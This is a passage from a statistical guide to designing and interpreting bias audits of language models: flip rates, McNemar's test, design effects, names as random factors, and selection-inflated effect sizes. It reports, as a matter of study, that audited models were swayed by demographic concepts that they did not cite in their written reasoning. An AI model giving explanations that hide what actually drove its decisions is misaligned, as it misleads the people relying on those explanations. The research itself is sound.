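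The expected flip rate is the floor, averaged over both names, plus the square of the effect.

Because the effect is squared, a small one adds very little to the flip rate. Suppose the model accepts a candidate 50% of the time under name A and 53% under name B. The floors are 50% and 49.82%, which average 49.91%. The effect adds 0.03², or 0.09 percentage points, bringing the flip rate to exactly 50%. A tester who measured the floor only under name A would also get 50% and see no excess. With probabilities of 60% and 63%, the flip rate is 47.4%, which is lower than name A's floor of 48%.

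McNemar's test needs far fewer pairs than comparing the overall flip rate with the floor, because it compares the number of flips in each direction. In an audit made up entirely of 50%-against-53% cases, the sample-size formula for paired prompts gives about 4,400 pairs for 80% power. Distinguishing a flip rate of 50% from a floor of 49.91% would take about 2.4 million pairs, even if the tester knew the floor exactly.

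The test remains valid however unstable the model is, even with only one run per prompt, because random flips are equally likely in either direction. But instability raises the discordance rate, so the test needs more pairs. When effects are small, the discordance rate is close to the floor, which is the rate at which the model disagrees with itself on identical prompts. A tester can therefore estimate it by running the prompts twice with the same name. Detecting a 3-point difference takes roughly 760 independent pairs if the floor is 8.7%, and roughly 2,070 if it is 23.7%.

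Flip rates are more useful when the effect is concentrated in a few cases. The formula applies to each case separately, so an audit's flip rate includes the average of the squared effects. If a name turns a certain no into a certain yes in 3% of cases and doesn't change the rest, it adds the full 3 points to the flip rate. If the floor is zero under both names, every flip is due to the name.

### Effects that cancel

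A signed test can miss a bias whose direction varies from case to case. A model might favour women's names for nursing jobs and men's names for engineering jobs, so that the average difference is close to zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this problem, using acceptance probabilities based on their primary model. These are the results for 300 cases, with one run per name:

| Effect of the name | Average flip rate | Simulated audits with a significant McNemar's test |
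|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Up 10 points in every case | 12.2% | 94.4% |
| Up 10 points in half the cases, down 10 in the rest | 11.7% | 5.2% |

The test detects the uniform bias almost every time and the mixed bias almost never, although the flip rates are nearly the same.

The flip rate is about 4 points higher with the mixed bias than with no effect, but the squared effects account for only about 0.6 points of that. The rest arises because many of the simulated cases started close to a certain yes or a certain no, and the shift made them less certain, so the model disagreed with itself more often under the second name. In cases that started nearer the middle, the same shift could have left the flip rate unchanged or lowered it.

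If the tester can predict which types of case might shift in which direction, the simplest remedy is to run a signed test on each type separately. Otherwise the tester needs to run each case several times under each name. The rate of disagreement between the names, minus the average rate of disagreement within each name, then estimates the average squared effect. Because the effects are squared, those in opposite directions don't cancel. Measuring the effect in any single case takes many more runs, about 385 under each name to detect a rise from 50% to 60%.

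### Six groups are more spread out than two runs

Morla and colleagues found another way to mistake instability for bias when an audit compares more than two groups. They gave each profile six kinds of name (White, Black and Hispanic, each male and female) and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores. In an earlier draft, they divided the average gap by the average difference between two runs of the same prompt and got about 2.4, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

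Six numbers spread further apart than two by chance alone. The difference between two ordinary dice rolls averages 1.9, while the gap between the highest and lowest of six rolls averages 4.1, even though the dice are identical. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 1.128σ for two draws and 2.534σ for six, which is 2.25 times as large. Chance therefore accounts for nearly all of the 2.4.

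Yes-or-no answers have the same problem. If a model ignores names and accepts each applicant 10% of the time, two runs of the same prompt disagree in 18% of cases, and six runs don't all agree in 47%. An audit that counts a flip whenever any of six groups gets a different answer needs to compare that count with six runs of the same prompt.

Morla and colleagues corrected the error by comparing each six-group gap with the gap that six draws of run-to-run noise would produce. The gap exceeded the noise in 32 of 40 combinations of model, domain and prompt style under the old comparison, and in 10 under the new one. Most of those 10 came from a model that barely varied between runs, which makes the ratio of gap to noise unreliable because the noise is close to zero.

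They also tested whether the same groups tended to score higher across profiles. They shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled group averages differed as much as the real ones. Four of the 34 combinations in their main analysis were significant after correction for multiple testing, all in hiring. The effects were small. The standard deviation of the group effects was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the run-to-run noise, and the highest and lowest group averages were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale.

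White men's names had the lowest average in all four. The evidence for this direction is weaker than the evidence that the groups differ, because the test doesn't identify which group is lowest. Two other combinations narrowly missed significance. White men were also lowest in one of them, but Black men were lowest in the other, which had the largest gap in the study (4.5 points). White men did come last in both the 12 original hiring profiles and the 12 added later, which would happen by chance 1 time in 36 if each of the six groups were equally likely to come last. But each group had only five first names, so those particular names could be the cause, and three of the four models came from Anthropic.

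### More cases or more runs per case?

An auditor with a fixed budget can test many cases once or fewer cases several times. For estimating an average effect, more cases are better. Suppose that the auditor runs *n* cases *m* times under each name. Let *f* be the floor averaged over cases and names, and let τ (tau) be the standard deviation of the name's effect from case to case. The variance of the estimated average effect is

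$$\text{Var} = \frac{\tau^2 + f/m}{n}$$

The floor appears because a single yes-or-no answer has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The difference between one answer under each name therefore has variance $p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)$, which is the average of the two floors. Averaging over *m* runs divides this variance by *m* but does not reduce the differences between cases.

If the budget allows *T* pairs of prompts in total, then *n* = *T*/*m*, and the variance becomes

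$$\text{Var} = \frac{m\tau^2 + f}{T}$$

The noise term *f*/*T* is the same however the auditor divides the budget, but the other term grows with every repeat, so one run per name is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for choosing between prompts and responses.

The next table assumes a total of 2,000 pairs, a floor of 8.7% and an effect that varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10 points. The floor comes from Bellibatlu and colleagues, but the standard deviation is only an illustration.

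| Cases | Runs per name | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.70 points | 2.0 points |
| 400 | 5 | 0.83 points | 2.3 points |
| 200 | 10 | 0.97 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 20 | 1.20 points | 3.4 points |

Repeats become worthwhile when an auditor can't get more cases. With 200 cases, going from one run per name to ten reduces the standard error from 2.2 points to 0.97. More runs can't bring it below 0.71, because the 200 cases are only a sample of the cases the auditor cares about. Repeats can also be worthwhile when new cases cost money to write and check. If a new case costs as much as *C* pairs of prompts, the best number of runs per name is about $\sqrt{Cf/\tau^2}$. With the values in the table, that is about nine runs when *C* is 10.

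Once the cases are fixed, the auditor can give more runs to the unstable ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends a short first round to estimate the standard deviation of the answers to each question, then a second round with runs allocated in proportion to it. A case the model accepts half the time would get five runs for every three given to a case it accepts 10% of the time. In the clinical study, this would concentrate the extra runs on the minority of decisions that had changed at all.

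Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs each over 50 profiles with two. In their simulations, both designs had 97% power to detect a shift of half a noise standard deviation in one group, using 108 and 100 calls per group respectively. They prefer the third run because it gives a better estimate of the noise. However, they assume that a name shifts every profile's score by the same amount (τ = 0), in which case only the total number of runs matters. If the effect varies between profiles, the 50-profile design has an advantage that their simulations leave out.

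## Why can thousands of prompts carry the information of a few dozen?

Suppose an auditor writes 40 job applications and sends each one under 50 different pairs of names. That makes 2,000 prompt pairs, but they may carry little more information than 40 would, because answers that share a case, a name or a wording are related. The sample-size formulas above assume independent pairs, so they exaggerate what this audit can detect. To support a claim about a demographic group, an audit needs enough names, cases and wordings as well as enough prompts.

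### The design effect

Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. Here, the 50 pairs that share an application form one cluster. If every cluster contains *m* pairs, clustering multiplies the variance of the average paired difference by

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

In this formula, ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in paired differences that lies between cases. (Earlier, ρ instead stood for the agreement between the two answers in a pair.) If ρ is 0, the case doesn't affect how the model responds to the names. If ρ is 1, every pair from the same case gives the same difference, so pairs after the first add no information.

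The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If *m* paired differences are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance *m*σ². If they instead have a correlation of ρ with one another, each difference also has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the *m* − 1 others. The variance of the sum is then *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ², which is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times the variance for independent differences.

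With 50 pairs per case and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 340. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so at a discordance rate of 15% the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.4 to 5.9 points. (The match with the design effect of 5.9 is a coincidence.) The next table shows the same audit with other values of ρ.

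| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of pairs | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2,000 | 2.4 points |
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 1,010 | 3.4 points |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 340 | 5.9 points |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 78 | 12.2 points |
| 1 | 50.0 | 40 | 17.1 points |

Sending more prompts based on the same applications barely helps. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of cases divided by ρ. This limit is 400 in the main example, so even a million pairs from these 40 applications couldn't lower the minimum detectable effect below about 5.4 points. Spreading the original 2,000 pairs over 400 applications would lower it to 2.9 points.

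A ρ of 0.1 is plausible. The previous section's illustration, with an instability floor of 8.7% and an effect that varied between cases with a standard deviation of 10 points, implies a ρ of about 0.10. But ρ can vary a great deal between kinds of test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which credits the formula to a 1965 book by Leslie Kish, measured ρ for ordinary benchmark scores. It was 0.74 for school maths problems generated from the same template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software repository. A maths score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points if the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points if they came from ten.

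The simple formula predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8. Qiu measured 3.5 on held-out problems. The formula underestimated the increase because the 100-template samples included a large share of the available templates, which made their scores unusually stable. A version that accounts for this predicted the ratio almost exactly.

Paired differences probably have a lower ρ than scores do, because pairing cancels out the difficulty of each case. When Qiu adjusted for the difficulty of the programming tasks, the typical ρ fell from 0.034 to 0.012. But pairing doesn't remove clustering altogether. Kotawala compared neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, and adjusting for the questions' 14 subjects raised that number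 to six.

Small clusters reduce the effective sample size much less, because the design effect can't exceed *m*. Gao and colleagues built only four pairs of candidates for each job posting, so after accounting for clustering by posting, their 24,024 pairs carry as much information as at least 6,006 independent pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the minimum detectable effect could rise from about 0.4 points to at most 0.9.

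In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) used the design effect to plan a fairness test for Iraq before running any model. In one part of the test, a model writes about people from different regions or communities, and raters compare the two texts in each pair. They planned for 100 pairs, allowing for two pairs per template and a ρ of 0.3. This gives a design effect of 1.3, which raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.32 standard deviations of the paired differences. The value of 0.3 is a guess, since there are no data yet, but a wrong guess would matter little because the design could still detect an effect of 0.40 standard deviations even if ρ were 1.

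### Names set their own limit

A model may respond differently to "Emily" and "Allison", even though both names suggest a White woman. An auditor who finds a difference between two groups using five names for each has shown it only for those ten names. Whether it extends to other names depends on how much the model's answers vary between names within a group.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the same problem in research on language and called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers would compare two kinds of words using a small sample of each. Their statistics accounted for the chance that other people would respond differently, but not for the chance that other words would give a different result. They treated the words as a fixed factor, as if no other words existed, when they should have treated them as a random factor, meaning a sample from a larger set.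 Katie Wolsiefer, writing on tests of implicit attitudes, warns that significant results obtained this way may fail to replicate with different but comparable materials.

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) found the mistake throughout social psychology. For example, psychologists measured attitudes to racial groups by showing people pictures of particular African American and White individuals, but their analyses seldom accounted for how the choice of pictures could affect the results. A name-substitution test has the same structure, with names in place of pictures. Their later *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017) covers the design and statistical power of such studies.

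If an audit runs each of *n* cases under *k* names per group, names and cases are crossed factors, because every name meets every case. The variance of the estimated difference between two groups is then roughly

$$\text{Var} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{f}{nk}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between names within a group. As in the previous section, τ is the standard deviation of the group effect between cases and *f* is the instability floor. The 2 appears because each group has its own sample of names. The formula does not account for names that matter only in some cases.

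Adding cases shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged. With five names per group and a σ of 2 points, the first term alone gives a standard error of √(2 × 4/5), or 1.26 points. The minimum detectable effect is 2.80 times the standard error, so it cannot fall below about 3.5 points, however many cases the auditor adds. In practice the limit is about 4.0 points, because the auditor has to estimate σ from only ten names.

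The table below shows the minimum detectable effect in points, using the same σ and the previous section's values of τ (10 points) and *f* (8.7%). The value of σ is illustrative, and a real audit would have to measure it.

| Names per group | 40 cases | 400 cases | 4,000 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

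Running 4,000 cases under five names per group takes 40,000 prompts, as does running 400 cases under 50 names per group. The first design can detect a difference between groups as small as 3.6 points, and the second can detect one as small as 1.9 points.

Crossing every name with every case is also wasteful when there are many cases. With 50 names per group and 2,000 cases, the auditor can give each case one pair of names, so that each name appears in 40 cases. This takes only 4,000 prompts and can detect a difference of about 2.2 points.

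An auditor who makes a claim only about the names tested can leave out the σ term. This might be reasonable for a company checking how its system treats its actual applicants' names. But most audits draw conclusions about race or gender, and those conclusions depend on names the auditor didn't test.

More names don't help if the names are badly chosen. The research-methods blog Data Colada criticizes papers on this subject for calling for dozens or hundreds of stimuli while paying little attention to how researchers should select them, as if any set were a random sample. If all the Black-sounding names on a list also suggest a lower social class, using fifty of them instead of five won't help separate the effect of race from that of class.

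### Error bars that allow for clusters

The simplest correction is a clustered standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language model benchmarks and gives a version for paired differences, which can be written as

$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where *N* is the number of pairs, $d_i$ is a paired difference and $\bar d$ is the average of all of them. The analyst first adds up the deviations from the average within each case *c*. If they are unrelated, positive and negative deviations mostly cancel. If most pairs from a case deviate in the same direction, the sum is large, and squaring it makes the standard error larger too.

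On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was 3.05 times the ordinary one. That corresponds to a design effect of 9.3, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio of standard errors was only 1.10. Miller advises evaluators to report the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

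Another option is to bootstrap over cases, which means redrawing whole cases at random, each with all its pairs. Redrawing individual pairs would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow.

Both methods, in their basic form, allow for only one kind of cluster. An analysis clustered by case still treats the names as fixed. A mixed model can handle both at once by describing each paired difference as

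$$d_{ij} = \Delta + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where Δ is the average effect, $a_i$ is the departure from it in case *i*, $b_j$ is the departure for name pair *j*, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The model estimates how widely the *a*'s and *b*'s vary and uses that spread to calculate the uncertainty in Δ. For yes-or-no answers, analysts usually fit a logistic version to the answers themselves.

A leave-one-name-out check, which recalculates the result without each name in turn, is cruder but easy to understand. If dropping one name removes most of the effect, the audit has found an effect of that name that may not extend to the group. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of patients with other groups' names slightly higher than that of patients with White men's names. The difference was 0.133 points on a 0-to-10 scale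 when the White man was called Greg Baker, but only 0.010 when he was called Todd Walsh. With two names per group, no analysis can establish which of them is typical of White men's names.

### Too few clusters

All of these methods estimate how much clusters vary by comparing the clusters in the audit, so they become unreliable with few clusters. An analyst with 40 cases can partly compensate by using a multiplier of 2.02 instead of 1.96 for a 95% interval, and one with six cases would need 2.57. But the larger multiplier doesn't help if the six cases happen to resemble each other.

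Qiu found that when 100 maths problems came from ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true score only 51% of the time. Bootstrapping over templates raised this to 85%. For programming tasks, bootstrapping over repositories gave intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

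Qiu's solution is to estimate ρ from earlier data with more clusters, then widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With this correction, between 93% and 98% of intervals in the concentrated samples contained the true score. Auditors could similarly measure the variation between names once, in an audit with many names, and use that estimate in later audits with only a few.

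Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reached a similar conclusion about small benchmarks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal distribution for averages of many observations.) In their simulations of clustered benchmarks with up to 100 questions, intervals based on either ordinary or clustered standard errors contained the true value less often than they should have. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model worked at every sample size, one which assumes that each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution.

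The comparison favoured the Bayesian model because the simulated data came from exactly the distributions it assumed. Bowyer and colleagues also tested the model with mismatched assumptions, and report that it generally did no worse than the standard methods. But a Bayesian model relies more on its assumptions when there are few clusters, so with five names its answer depends partly on how much the analyst expected names to vary.

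Exact tests avoid the normal approximation, but having few clusters limits how small their p-values can be. A sign-flip test uses the average paired difference in each case. If the names make no difference, each average is as likely to be positive as negative. With six cases, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031, the same as with six discordant pairs, even if each average comes from a million prompts.

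Six cases can produce a p-value below 0.05, but not one low enough to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pain-management audit compared seven groups of patients with White men, and its correction required the smallest of the seven p-values to be below about 0.007. Its six original cases could not have met that threshold, however biased the model was. Meeting it takes at least nine cases, and the audit relied mainly on a second set of 50.

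### One wording, one kind of cue

Many audits use a single prompt wording and a single kind of cue. This gives them a sample of one for each, so no standard error they compute can account for how the effect varies across wordings or kinds of cue.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, describe a distortion that may come from the wording alone. They inserted racial labels into template sentences, such as a definition of a cartoonist, and had models classify each sentence's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. Across three sets of templates, many models wrongly classified sentences about White people as negative unusually often.

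Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the models were reacting to an unusual phrase. They hypothesize that "White president" is rare in training data and tends to appear in particular contexts, because American writers often mention that a president or a cartoonist is Black but rarely mention that one is White. If they are right, adding more sentences of the same form would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the effect of race.

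*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the kind of cue matters. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking for advice on medical care, salaries and the law. The prompts signalled the user's race through a first name, an explicit statement, African American Vernacular English, or a previous conversation with a user from that group. Every cue except the dialect also signalled gender. For each prompt, they measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without a cue.

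Different cues for the same racial group had only partly similar effects. The shifts caused by names and by explicit statements correlated at about 0.84, but those caused by dialect correlated at an average of 0.49 with those caused by the other cues. On average, the kind of cue mattered more than the group. Shifts correlated at 0.98 between Black and White cues of the same kind, compared with 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group.

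Three separate lists of names, with 50 names for each combination of race and gender, gave almost identical shifts (a correlation of 0.99). But the shifts for Black and White names also had a correlation of about 0.99 with each other, so much of the similarity may come from the note that introduced the name, which was the same for every user. The correlation between lists therefore doesn't establish that the small difference between Black and White names would be similar across all three.

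Tonneau and colleagues also compared the direction of the bias across nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least two cues produced clearly opposite racial biases. An audit with a single cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The majority may be wrong, though, and the cues differ in more than the group they signal. Dialect changes the wording of the whole request, and an earlier conversation adds length and new topics.

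The cues also differ in how clearly they signal race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on which list the name came from.

The 14.8 million prompts are heavily clustered, because they come from 185 descriptions of symptoms, 100 job profiles and 197 legal scenarios. Most of the examples above have far fewer distinct cases, though, and the disagreement between cues is too large and widespread to come from a few unusual cases. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users would give and reporting each cue's result along with the range, because a pooled average would hide the disagreement.

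## How large are the effects that audits report, and how much does selection exaggerate them?

Most demographic differences that recent audits report in yes-or-no decisions are between 1 and 6 percentage points, and the largest are about 12. The true differences are often smaller. An audit that lists only its statistically significant results tends to keep the estimates that chance pushed up. If the audit is also too small to detect the true effects reliably, the sizes it reports may be twice the true ones.

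### How one audit found 52 effects

Arcuschin and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for biases that nobody had thought to test for and that models don't mention when they explain their decisions. They audited seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Google's Gemma 3, by having them decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students to a university.

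OpenAI's o3 model read 30 sample cases from each task and proposed "concepts" that might sway a decision, such as fluency in Spanish or the ethnicity a name suggests. A second model wrote two versions of each case, one with the concept and one without. A third model checked whether the two versions differed in anything else that could matter, and this check removed 235 of 556 concepts. For example, the versions meant to vary a school's prestige often changed the degree as well, from a bachelor's to a two-year qualification.

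The audited model then wrote out its reasoning and decided once on each version. If it cited the concept as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant responses, the researchers dropped the concept, because they wanted only hidden effects. Some of the effects they dropped were much larger than those they kept. In one test, for instance, living near the job raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 percentage points, and the model discussed location openly. Of the 90 concepts the researchers tested on GPT-4.1 in the hiring task, they dropped 59 because the model cited them and 25 because the effect was not significant, and reported the other six.

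The researchers tested each reported concept on between 766 and 2,500 pairs, using McNemar's test. Testing many concepts risks false alarms. If 76 concepts had no effect, a threshold of 0.05 would still flag about four of them. The researchers therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. They put the number of concepts at 30 to 190 per model, so the corrected threshold ranged from about 0.0016 down to 0.0003, depending on the model.

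They also tested in stages, starting with 200 cases and adding more each time. After each stage, they stopped testing a concept if the evidence was already strong enough or if its chance of reaching significance had fallen below 1%. They estimate that this saved about a third of the cost, which came to $5,043.

The 52 effects that survived average 3.4 points, with a median of 3.1 and a range from 1.5 to 6.0. Each is a combination of a concept and a model, and some concepts overlap, including six gender concepts in the hiring task alone, so these are not 52 separate biases. Their directions agree completely. Leaving Grok aside, all 22 gender effects favour women, and all 21 effects that the researchers group under race and ethnicity favour minorities. Grok's three effects point the same way. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have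 no direct evidence for this.

### Why 17 of the intervals include zero

Every effect passed a strict test, but 17 of the 52 published confidence intervals include zero because the intervals ignore the pairing. In one of the loan results, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 6.0 percentage points more often when the application described them as belonging to an ethnic minority. The p-value across 1,490 pairs was 2.7 × 10⁻¹³, which places the estimate about 7.3 standard errors from zero. The published interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points would place it only 3.6 standard errors from zero. The p-value implies that about 10% of the pairs were discordant and that a paired interval would run from about 4.4 to 7.6 points.

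For smaller effects, the same error is enough to make the interval include zero. GPT-4.1 approved loans for women 1.7 percentage points more often, with a published interval from −0.9 to 4.2. To pass a significance threshold of 0.0016, the estimate had to be at least 3.2 standard errors from zero, so a paired interval could be no wider than about 0.6 to 2.8 points.

Replacing the intervals would correct their width, but they would still be centred on the same 52 estimates. The researchers selected those estimates because they were significant, and estimates selected this way tend to be too large.

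### What selection does to an estimate

A statistically significant estimate can have the wrong sign, which *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls a Type S error, or the wrong magnitude, which it calls a Type M error. The paper measures Type M error with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. To calculate it, an analyst assumes a true effect, imagines repeating the study many times, and looks only at the repetitions that reach significance.

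A 2007 study of 2,972 Americans found that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The 8-point difference had a standard error of about 3.3 points, so only a difference of at least about 6.5 points could have been statistically significant. Other research has found influences on the sex ratio of around 1 point, with changes as large as 3 points only under poverty and famine. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time, and its size would on average be eight times the true difference.

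The amount of exaggeration depends on statistical power. At the 5% significance level, significant estimates average 1.12 times the true effect at 80% power and about 1.4 times at 50% power. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the ratio at 2.9 at 13% power. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) shows that every significant estimate is too large when power is below 50%, because the true effect is then smaller than the smallest estimate that can reach significance. Sign errors are much rarer, and Gelman and Carlin consider them a problem only when power is below about 10%.

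These calculations depend on the true effect, which nobody knows, but an analyst can repeat them for several plausible values. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, has a different reservation. He wouldn't typically use the tools directly because he doesn't want to summarize results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since the 2014 article recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. Audits do filter their results by significance, though, so it still helps to know how that filtering affects the results.

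### Are the published sizes lower bounds?

Arcuschin and colleagues write that their effect sizes "should be read as lower bounds", because the Bonferroni correction, the staged testing and the quality check all suppress borderline findings. That is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but not that they underestimated the size of the ones they found.

If a concept's true effect is 2 points and an audit tests it on 1,600 pairs with a discordance rate of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2/1600), or 1.12 points. At a significance threshold of 0.001, an estimate must be at least 3.29 standard errors from zero, or about 3.7 points, to be significant. The audit therefore has only about 7% power, and its significant estimates average 4.2 points, about twice the true effect.

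With the usual threshold of 0.05, the same audit would have 43% power, and its significant estimates would average 3.0 points. The Bonferroni correction therefore makes the reported sizes larger, because an estimate needs a larger chance error to pass a stricter threshold.

Sign errors are not a concern here. A significant estimate with the wrong sign would have to lie more than five standard errors below the true effect, which would happen in about three of every million significant results.

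The worked case uses a discordance rate of 20%, the top of the 5% to 20% range that Arcuschin and colleagues observed. The exact p-values they give for six of their 52 effects imply rates of roughly 8% to 16%. The table shows how the results for a true effect of 2 points change with the discordance rate, with 1,600 pairs and a threshold of 0.001 held fixed.

| Discordance rate | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average significant estimate |
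|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 points | 61% | 2.3 points |
| 10% | 2.6 points | 22% | 3.1 points |
| 20% | 3.7 points | 7% | 4.2 points |

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports the same pattern in accuracy comparisons between two language-processing systems. Statistically significant differences exaggerate the true differences more when the two systems agree less often.

Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that their design could typically detect effects of about 4 to 5 points with 80% power, assuming that 20% of pairs are discordant. They describe this as in line with the effects they found, but those average 3.4 points. Either the discordance rates were mostly below 20%, or the design had less than 80% power to detect many of the effects, and probably both are true. The smallest effect, 1.5 points, could have reached significance only if fewer than about 5% of pairs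 were discordant.

An average of 3.4 points among significant results is weak evidence of how large the true effects are. At a discordance rate of 10%, significant estimates would average 3.4 points if the true effects were 3 points, 3.1 if they were 2, and 2.9 if they were 1. But the audit would detect smaller effects less often, and a 1-point effect would reach significance only about 2% of the time. In both hiring and lending, the researchers found gender effects in five of the seven models. That would be unlikely if the true effects were only 1 point, even though the researchers tested several versions of the gender concept.

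Estimates far above the significance threshold need little correction for selection. Claude's 6-point effect in lending is more than seven standard errors from zero, so selection can hardly have changed it. Estimates that barely passed the threshold are more doubtful.

The audit may understate the average bias because the researchers removed any concept that a model openly cited, and some of those concepts may have had larger effects than the ones that remained. Their removal doesn't imply that the published figure for any individual effect is too low.

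### Stopping early adds to the exaggeration

A researcher who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they are significant will tend to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up. Arcuschin and colleagues controlled false alarms with an O'Brien–Fleming rule, which sets a much stricter threshold at the early stages, but this rule does not prevent exaggerated estimates.

In the worked case, the estimate has to lie at least 3.29 standard errors from zero at the end of the test. Halfway through, the rule multiplies this threshold by √2, to 4.65. The standard error is also √2 times larger then, because the audit has used only half the pairs. The smallest estimate that could stop the test halfway is therefore 7.4 points, twice the 3.7 needed at the end.

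*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes the same problem in online experiments that use Bayesian statistics. It cites work by Schönbrodt and Wagenmakers showing that underpowered experiments of this kind overestimate the effect when they stop early, and that the overestimate grows as power falls.

The published results fit this pattern. *Biases in the Blind Spot* lists 51 of the 52 effects in its results tables and marks those whose tests stopped early. The 35 marked effects average 3.8 points, and the other 16 average 2.7. Some of this gap is real, because tests of larger true effects also tend to stop sooner.

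A separate check by Arcuschin and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the effects are without selection. They took nine concepts from the hiring task, generated new paired résumés three times, and ran all 1,336 or so cases through Gemma 3 12B without stopping early. Four of the concepts had been significant in the main audit, with published effects of 2.8 to 5.1 points. In the check, those four averaged 1.6 points, and the five that had not been significant averaged 2.0.

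The published effects for those four concepts came from other models, and the check ran at temperature 0 instead of 0.7, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to selection. Still, a "significant" label in the main audit didn't predict a larger effect in this model.

The best remedy is to retest the flagged concepts on new cases and report every new estimate, significant or not. Chance is then as likely to make an estimate too low as too high. Testing all 52 effects on 2,000 new pairs each would take 208,000 responses, or about $320 at the audit's average price per response, plus the cost of writing the cases.

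Without new data, an analyst can shrink the estimates towards zero. If the true effects of all the concepts vary around zero with variance *V*, and an estimate has standard error *s*, the analyst multiplies it by

$$\frac{V}{V + s^2}$$

If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (*V* = 2.25), an estimate of 4.2 points with a standard error of 1.12 shrinks to 2.7. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the estimate shrinks only to 3.7. The result depends heavily on *V*, and *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* warns that a badly chosen assumption can leave most of the bias in place or even increase it. Auditors who test dozens of concepts can estimate *V* from their own data, but only if they use all the results, including those that weren't significant.

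### What it costs to test many hypotheses

Testing more hypotheses requires a stricter threshold and therefore more pairs, but the number of pairs rises slowly. At a threshold of 0.05, the number needed for 80% power is 7.85ψ/Δ², where ψ is the discordance rate and Δ the true difference. At 0.001, the Bonferroni threshold for 50 tests, 7.85 becomes (3.29 + 0.84)², or 17.1, so each test needs only 2.2 times as many pairs as a single test would. Detecting a 2-point effect at the 0.001 threshold takes about 4,300 pairs at a discordance rate of 10% and 8,500 at 20%, which is more than Arcuschin and colleagues had for any concept.

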